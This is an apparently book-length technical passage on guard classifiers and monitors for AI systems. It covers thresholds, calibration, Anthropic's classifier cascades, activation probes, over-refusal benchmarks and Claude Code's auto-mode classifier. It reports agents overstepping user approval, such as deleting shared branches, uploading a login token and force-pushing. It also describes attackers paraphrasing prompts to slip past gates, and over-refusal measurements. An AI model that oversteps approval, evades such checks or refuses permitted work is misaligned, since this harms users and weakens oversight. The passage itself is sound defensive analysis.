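Suppose we assign a harm of 4 to a miss, 1 to a wrongful block and 0.05 to a referral. Without referrals, the best threshold for blocking is 20%. With them, expected harm is lowest when the gate passes outputs with scores up to 1.25%, blocks those with scores of at least 95%, and refers the rest. The best blocking threshold rises to 95% even though a miss is still worse than a wrongful block.

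That result assumes that the gate refers the outputs in the middle. If the designer kept the 95% threshold but passed everything below it, an output with a 90% chance of being forbidden would have an expected loss of 3.6, compared with 0.1 for blocking it. If each referral added a loss of more than 0.8 in this example, the gate should never make one. A softer response than a refusal would lower C_wrong, and with it the threshold for using that response.

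Na tested abstention on his own guard, ResponseGuard. When it abstained on the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Few services could send half their traffic to a reviewer, but the share that needs a referral may be much smaller if violations are rare and most permitted outputs are easy to recognise.

The rule also relies on accurate probabilities. If they are wrong, a designer may do better by tuning the two thresholds separately on test data, but even tuned thresholds may not suit a new setting. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case when its confidence is high enough and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. Without special training for calibration, the guard did well on the cases it decided, but in new settings, such as judging the actions of AI agents, it would have deferred most cases.

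### Conformal risk control and its main assumption

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold from test cases without trusting the scores as probabilities. To cap wrongful blocks, we collect n permitted outputs at random from past traffic and have the classifier score them. We then choose the lowest threshold at which the number of these outputs that the gate would block, k, satisfies

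(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a,

where a is the highest acceptable chance of blocking the next permitted output. For a cap of 0.05% and 9,999 test outputs, the threshold can block at most four of them. With fewer than 1,999 test outputs, even a threshold that blocks none of them fails the condition.

For the proof, suppose the next permitted output comes from the same source as the other n. If we rank all n + 1 outputs by score, the new one is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. The gate blocks it only if it is among the top k + 1, so the chance of blocking it is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). This guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will have low recall at the chosen threshold.

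The guarantee holds on average over possible test samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher false positive rate than the designer wanted. The method also needs accurate labels, because it counts how often the classifier blocks outputs that someone has judged to be permitted.

The method's most important assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. It can also cap misses if the test cases are forbidden outputs, but an attacker can easily break that guarantee. Suppose a gate misses 1% of the forbidden outputs in past traffic. An attacker might try 200 different wordings, find one that scores low enough to pass, and use it for every later request. The miss rate for those requests would be 100%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models' scores vary between paraphrases, especially in smaller models, so an attacker has some variation to exploit.

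A cap on false positives is less vulnerable to this kind of attack, since users with legitimate requests don't usually look for wordings the gate will block. It can still fail when ordinary use changes, for example when a service adds a new language or replaces the model that writes the answers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers written by Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers written by another model, Solar. After such a change, the designer needs new test cases and a new threshold.

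Amer and colleagues recommend that a ban on a type of output specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected adversary. Stating all three lets people notice when a guarantee no longer applies. If a rule simply forbids any violation, readers can't tell from it what its designer has tested.

### How well guard models' scores match reality

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Testers group a classifier's verdicts into bins by its confidence in them. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. Suppose a classifier makes 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98% and gets 85% of them right, and makes another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. Its expected calibration error is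 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5, or 11.4 percentage points.

That happens to equal the best average result for judging responses in Liu and colleagues' study of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The best average for judging prompts was 14.4%. Several guards had confidence above 90% in most of their verdicts, far more often than their accuracy justified. Calibration was worse on prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, where even the guard with the best classification performance had a calibration error of 34.9%.

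Newer measurements are somewhat better but still vary widely. Lek and colleagues tested 13 models on seven benchmarks and found average errors between 8.75% and 25.8%. Their own model had the lowest error, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%. Na reports an error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard. The 8.75% and 4.3% figures come from the guards' own developers, who used different benchmarks, so they don't show which guard is better calibrated.

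An average can also hide large differences between tests. WildGuard's error in Lek and colleagues' study was 2.1% on one set of responses and 23.8% on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Guards may also judge the request when they should judge the answer. When Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. Guards with separate instructions for judging prompts and responses mostly avoided this.

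Like accuracy, expected calibration error is a weak guide when violations are rare. If one output in 10,000 is forbidden, a classifier that scores every output zero has a calibration error of 0.01%, even though it catches nothing. A designer who wants to block outputs that score above 95% needs to know what share of those outputs are forbidden. Expected calibration error is an average over all traffic, so those outputs barely affect it.

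Temperature scaling can correct some overconfidence. It converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, divides that by a constant chosen on test data, and converts the result back. With a constant of 2, a score of 99% becomes about 91%. Na used it to reduce ResponseGuard's error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The correction makes the cost formula more reliable but can't improve recall at a fixed false positive rate, because it doesn't change how the outputs rank.

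### How large a test must be

A designer can estimate error rates by checking the gate's verdicts on a random sample. If the false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no wrongful blocks among n independent permitted outputs is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A test with no wrongful blocks in 6,000 permitted outputs therefore supports a false positive rate below about 0.05% at 95% confidence.

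If the gate wrongly blocks even one output, the required sample rises to about 9,500. The gate would need to process 600,000 permitted outputs without a wrongful block to support a rate below 0.0005%.

Published tests are often much smaller. Lek and colleagues found that LLaDA-Guard made no false positives on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attempts to hijack a model. By the rule of three, a test of that size supports only a false positive rate below about 0.9% on prompts of that kind. If one in 10,000 cases were a violation, a classifier with a 0.9% false positive rate and 90% recall would block mostly harmless cases, and only about 1% of those it blocked would be violations.

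Testing precision directly takes much less human work. If reviewers examine 59 randomly chosen blocks and find them all correct, they can be 95% confident that precision is above 95%, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a gate with 90% recall must examine about 650,000 outputs to produce 59 blocks, but people only have to read those 59. The designer should plan for a larger sample, because even a gate with a true precision of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing this test.

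Recall is harder to measure on real traffic. In the same example, only about one passed output in 100,000 is a miss, so reviewers would find about ten misses if they read a million passed outputs. Testers therefore usually measure recall on attacks they have collected or written, and the result depends on how closely those resemble the attacks the gate will face.

### When labelling errors are larger than the rate being measured

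These calculations assume that the reviewers' labels are right. Suppose reviewers labelled 6,000 outputs in a test set as permitted but were wrong about one in 1,000, so six are really forbidden. A perfect gate would block those six and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is twice the 0.05% limit and 200 times the rate needed for 95% precision in the earlier example.

Reviewers who wrongly label permitted outputs as violations can make a classifier's measured recall too low. Suppose a million outputs include 100 true violations, and reviewers mislabel one in every 1,000 permitted outputs. They would add about 1,000 false violations. A perfect classifier would block only the 100 true ones, so its measured recall would be about 9% (100 of 1,100).

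Designers can reduce the problem by having several experts re-examine each disputed verdict, which is practical when there are few blocks. But if the experts re-examine only the cases where the gate's verdict differs from the original label, they will miss cases where both are wrong. For example, if the gate wrongly blocks a safety manual and the first reviewer also labelled it as forbidden, nobody will look at it again. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of cases where the verdict and the label match, without seeing either.

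Some disputes over labels come from the policy rather than from careless labelling. To compare guards on public datasets, Lek and colleagues treated labels such as "harmful", "toxic" and "policy-violating" as a single "unsafe" category, although each dataset has its own rules. When they tested for false positives on harmless prompts, they left out any that annotators had marked as controversial. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes the cases in which a guard is most likely to be wrong.

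## Trained classifiers in two stages

A second classifier can ease the trade-off between wrongful blocks and missed violations by re-examining whatever the first one flags. The first can then flag more outputs, because its flags only trigger another check.

Anthropic has published a detailed account of such a gate, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which one classifier checked prompts and another checked answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) describes the redesigned version.

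### From written rules to a trained classifier

Training starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into a classifier in four steps:

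1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
2. Automatic translation and paraphrasing made the examples more varied.
3. A model wrote further prompts meant to get past the safeguards, known as jailbreaks.
4. The team added harmless conversations from contractors and trained a language model to tell the two kinds of content apart.

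A developer can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for people to label real conversations. But the classifier then learns the rules as the generating model interprets them. If that model wrote harmless answers when asked for harmful ones, the classifier would learn to block harmless answers.

The permitted half of the constitution matters for the same reason. An early prototype, tuned to resist attacks, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the permitted categories, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. The improved method refused about 1.74% when it used the prototype's constitution. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

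### Fixing the threshold on ordinary traffic

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version to maximise recall on a set of jailbreaks, subject to limits on false positives. The limits included a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach of capping one type of error and minimising the other.

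Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for several of their classifiers, setting the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. For 100,000 conversations, that means flagging the 100 with the highest scores. This rule doesn't require labelled conversations, but the 0.1% can include real violations as well as false positives.

The rule limits the number of blocks but not the share of them that are wrong. Ordinary traffic also differs between services. Two systems set to flag 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

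### Judging the answer together with its prompt

The original system's output classifier read only the answer. The sentence "double the amount and heat it for an hour" could come from a soup recipe or from instructions for making a weapon, and the answer alone may not show which. Glukhov and colleagues had noted that their strict impossibility result did not cover a gate that also reads the request.

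Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. They could reuse the existing input classifier for this without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system took about 50% more compute to run.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

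Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a gate that ran only at the end would act too late. A streaming classifier updates its score as tokens arrive, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds the threshold, the gate stops the answer.

The surrounding software must also stop a flagged answer promptly. In the 2025 tests, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This error caused one reported result that at first looked like a complete defeat of the classifier.

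Frequent scoring creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each token of a harmless answer independently had a one in 100,000 chance of getting a very high score. A gate that acted on single tokens would block about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers, which is 20 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's later system flagged.

### A probe on the model's own activations

The later system uses a linear probe for the scoring that takes the least compute. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

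The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

The researchers averaged the logits over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token would not trigger a block. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −6 and one has a logit of 10, the average is −5, or a probability of about 0.7%, and the answer is not blocked. The token with a logit of 10 has a probability above 99.99% and would have triggered a block on its own. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

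Training is also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, because half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues weighted each position in proportion to the exponential of its averaged logit. A position with a logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −4, so harmless openings barely affect training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a heavy penalty. Averaging the logits and weighting the positions each helped, and doing both worked best.

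On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to defeat the safeguards, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from the Claude Haiku 4.5 model. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block answers by itself.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade sends an output to the second stage only if the first stage flags it, and blocks it only if the second stage flags it too. Let f₁ be the first stage's false positive rate. Let f₂ be the share of permitted outputs flagged by the first stage that the second stage also flags. Define r₁ and r₂ in the same way for forbidden outputs. Then

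false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

recall = r₁ × r₂.

As an invented example, take a million outputs, of which 100 are forbidden. Let r₁ be 98%, f₁ 5%, r₂ 92% and f₂ 0.9%.

| | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 98 | 49,995 |
| Blocked after the second stage | 90 | 450 |

The cascade has a false positive rate of 0.045% and a recall of 90%. The first stage alone would have blocked nearly 50,000 permitted outputs. Violations are so rare that even with the cascade, only one in six blocked outputs is a violation.

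The cascade's recall can't exceed that of the first stage, so the designer should tune the first stage for recall. The second stage determines what gets blocked, so it needs high precision. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone.

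The conditions in the definitions of f₂ and r₂ matter because the two stages may make the same mistakes. Suppose that the first stage wrongly flags 5% of permitted outputs and the second, tested alone, wrongly flags 0.2%. If their mistakes were independent, the cascade would wrongly block 0.01% of permitted outputs. But if the first stage also flagged every permitted output that the second wrongly flags, the cascade would wrongly block 0.2%, the same as the second stage alone. Both stages may well wrongly flag the answer to a harmless question about toxic chemicals, for example. A designer should therefore test the second stage on outputs that the first has flagged.

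Anthropic's production system uses the probe as its first stage and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. It then combines their logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe gives a probability of 90% and the classifier 40%, the combined score is about 74%. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The combination resisted attacks better than either the probe or the classifier alone.

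The same arithmetic explains why two stages save computation. If the first stage uses a third as much computation as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the cascade uses 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the computation needed to run the second stage on everything. If the first stage is instead a probe that needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the figure falls to about 5.5%.

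If any one of several safeguards can block a response on its own, false positives accumulate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested individual safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, and none led to more than 39 refusals. But for 56 of the prompts, at least one safeguard in a group of six led to a refusal.

### How much the successor improved

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four successive systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the counts and assume that every query is an independent attempt.

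| System | Vulnerabilities and queries | Rate per thousand queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

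The clearest result is that the production system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the exchange classifier and about 1/29 as much as the previous generation. Adding stages accounts for only part of this reduction. In the first cascade, a newer, better optimised second-stage model alone cut compute by a factor of three.

The evidence on safety is weaker because it rests on few cases. If the production system were no safer than the last generation, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between campaigns, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Experts outside the reward programme defeated the first cascade across all the questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

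The best-known comparison, a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, uses two different measures. The 0.38% was the increase over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% was the share of queries that the production system flagged during a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

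Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is a flag rate that also counts any real violations. The false positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be far lower.

The flag rate doesn't determine precision either. If 100 queries in a million were forbidden and recall were 90%, only 90 of the 500 flags would be correct, but if violations were more common, all 500 could be correct.

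### Probes at Google and Alibaba

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The study covers only prompts and leaves probes on the model's answers to future work.

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5. False positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because the team considered occasional mistakes on them acceptable.

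These weights make the false positive rate count ten times as much as the miss rate, which doesn't mean that one wrongful flag is ten times as bad as one miss. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point then adds about 10,000 times as many errors as raising the miss rate by the same amount. Weighting the false positive rate only ten times as heavily therefore implies that one miss is about 1,000 times as bad as one wrongful flag. Someone very concerned about misses can still choose a threshold that puts precision first.

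The table compares the probe they selected for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
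| Automatically generated attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two. Their cascade passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini. This is Chow's rule with a language model as the reviewer. Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score is enough to flag a prompt, so the system can catch attacks that the language model would have missed. One version had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

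Long prompts were the hardest to classify. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. A probe that used the highest running average instead missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

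*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, applies a similar design to the company's open Qwen models. It scores each token from the model's activations and can send flagged content to a separate guard that reasons about it. On a 122-billion-parameter model, the scoring added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time. Operators can set a different threshold for each category of harm, so a service could require stronger evidence for rude language than for weapons.

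### Guard models with a middle label

Some content is hard to classify because services have different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes open guard models with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or if reasonable policies could differ on it. The guard treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. A gate meant to block only clear violations would use loose mode.

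To create the middle label, the Qwen team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained a stricter and a more permissive model by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then had both models label the other half. The team labeled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. People may not disagree about the same examples.

The choice of mode strongly affects how well the guard classifies prompts. The report measures this with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which has more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Both modes use the same guard and differ only in how they treat controversial content.

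This model's reported average on seven sets of English prompts is 90.0, but that figure uses the better mode for each set. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard, PolyGuard. The choice matters less when the model classifies answers, where it averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both above the best rival's 79.9.

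F1 also depends on the share of violations in the test. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 92 if half the outputs are violations, but only 26 if 1% are. F1 scores help compare guards on the same test, but they don't predict how often a block will be correct in use.

A streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags an answer only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. This serves the same purpose as Anthropic's averaging, but two odd tokens in a row could still trigger it. In 86% of the labelled answers, the first flagged token fell within the sentence where human annotators said the problem began.

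### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Over-refusal benchmarks test how often a model or guard rejects harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts covering ten types of harm. OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety behaviour also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

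Current guards can do well on these tests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, had a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest. Lek and colleagues found that guards made more mistakes on NotInject, the set of harmless prompts with suspicious words, when the prompts had more of those words. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%.

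Results for similar guards can differ greatly between studies. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts went unanswered with an 8-billion-parameter guard, but that study also counted refusals by the model behind the guard, which explains some of the gap. Google's ShieldGemma had no false positives on NotInject. Yet *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, found that ShieldGemma models over-block severely. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and on who judges the responses.

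These benchmarks are also a poor guide to the false positive rate in ordinary use, because they consist of difficult cases. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Many of the benchmarks test classifiers only on prompts, whereas an output gate has to judge answers.

A low refusal rate does not always show good judgment. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or tightly controlled germ. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of requests that they should have refused.

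Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, to measure how well refusals matched the level of risk. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest tasks. However, a model can score higher by refusing tasks that may be legitimate, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment.

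Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models were recorded with the same reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this points to the service around the models rather than case-by-case reasoning by the models. They could not observe which component refused, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's classifiers.

A gate's average flag rate can hide wrongful blocks that fall on a small group of users. If one query in 10,000 came from a protein designer, a gate that refused all of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to its flag rate. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Gate designers should therefore measure false positives separately for the fields closest to the forbidden content, where legitimate users are most likely to be wrongly blocked.

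## Checking actions as an agent runs

A monitor checks each action just before it happens, so unlike a gate that reads a program before it runs, it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. The earlier two-step program simulates a computation and then deletes a protected file. A monitor can let the computation run without predicting whether it will end, and stop the program only if the program sends the operating system a request to delete the file. If the computation never ends, the program never sends that request and the monitor blocks nothing.

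### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps a program has taken so far and can do nothing except stop the program. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. They meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
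- Nothing that happens later can repair a run that has broken the rule.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. It allows every message until the program reads one, and after that it stops the program at the first attempt to send a message.

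Other reasonable rules fail one of the conditions. For example, a rule might forbid a program from revealing a secret through its replies. A reply of "yes" reveals something only if the program could have replied differently had the secret been different, but the monitor observes only the run that took place.

A rule that no customer may pay without receiving the service fails the second condition. A customer who pays first has broken the rule until the seller delivers, and the program might end before then, so the monitor would have to stop the payment. The monitor could instead require delivery before payment, but this stricter rule would forbid many ordinary purchases.

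The third condition excludes a rule that every user must eventually get access to a shared printer. However long someone has waited, they might still get access, so the monitor never has grounds to act. Adding a maximum waiting time turns this rule into a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later research that distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and studies monitors that can suppress or insert actions.

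### When an exact monitor exists

A monitor must also be able to compute its decisions. Amer and colleagues add this requirement in a theorem about traces, the sequences of actions that programs perform. In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden finite traces, and any continuation of a forbidden trace is also forbidden. Before each action, the monitor examines the trace so far and the proposed action, then either allows the action or stops the program. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any finite trace is forbidden.

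If an algorithm can decide whether a trace is forbidden, a monitor can enforce the policy exactly by running it before each action and stopping the program when the answer is "forbidden". Conversely, we can use an exact monitor to decide whether a trace is forbidden by giving it the actions one at a time. If it allows all of them, the trace is permitted, and if it stops at any point, the trace is forbidden. When no algorithm can decide the policy, every sound monitor prevents infinitely many permitted traces, and every complete one allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

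For a policy that forbids a named action, the algorithm only has to look for that action in the trace. An exact monitor therefore exists for "never delete this file", although no exact gate can enforce that rule by reading programs. The guarantee holds only if the designer has listed every harmful action and the monitor observes each action and can stop it in time. A monitor that checks typed commands for the word "delete" fails these conditions because a program can delete a file without using that word. A monitor that intercepts every deletion request to the operating system comes much closer to meeting them.

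Stopping a program partway can itself do damage. If a program deletes an old database and then attempts a forbidden action before building the replacement, an exact monitor will stop it and leave the user with no database. A gate that correctly judged the whole program in advance would have blocked it before it deleted anything.

The original difficulty returns when the harm lies in what the program delivers. Suppose an agent writes a script and emails it to a colleague, and the policy forbids sending any script that would delete the protected file. Writing text and sending email are ordinary actions, so the monitor has to judge the script itself. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on delivering them. When the script runs, a monitor on the colleague's computer could still exactly enforce the ban on deleting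 the file.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

The rules for a working agent are rarely lists of forbidden actions, because an action that one user wants may be disastrous for another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask for approval before doing either. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these approval decisions.

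Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of behaviour the company wanted to prevent, taken from an internal log. Claude had deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had approved.

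Auto mode handles a proposed action in one of three ways:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has already allowed by a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, on the grounds that version control (software that records each change) lets the user review them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

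The classifier is a language model with written instructions. It first checks the action against more than twenty block rules. These cover irreversible destruction and leaks of data, changes that weaken security, use of untrusted code or credentials, and actions that bypass review or affect other people's work. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

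Finally, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes the results of earlier actions because they might contain hostile instructions. In tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the proposed actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

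This design leaves the classifier without some facts it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted instructions.

### Error rates of the two stages

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic measured the results on three sets of actions.

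| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

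The resulting gate blocks on weaker evidence than its 0.4% false positive rate suggests. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, a gate with that rate and 83% recall would be correct in only about 17% of its blocks. For 95% of its blocks to be correct, about one checked action in twelve would have to be dangerous.

The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

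### Why the classifier misses a danger it has recognised

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of changes awaiting review), and Claude proposes a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission.

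Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter test of consent would presumably block more actions that users wanted, since people rarely spell out every step of a request.

A policy of blocking only clear violations is difficult to apply when an action is certain to be destructive but may not be a violation, because that depends on what the user meant. A classifier designed to block on strong evidence of danger will stop a force-push, but one designed to block only on strong evidence that the user didn't want it may not.

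A clear instruction from the user seems to be enough for auto mode to allow a call. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message had instructed the agent to make. This is reasonable if the user understands the consequences, but it offers little protection against the user's own mistakes.

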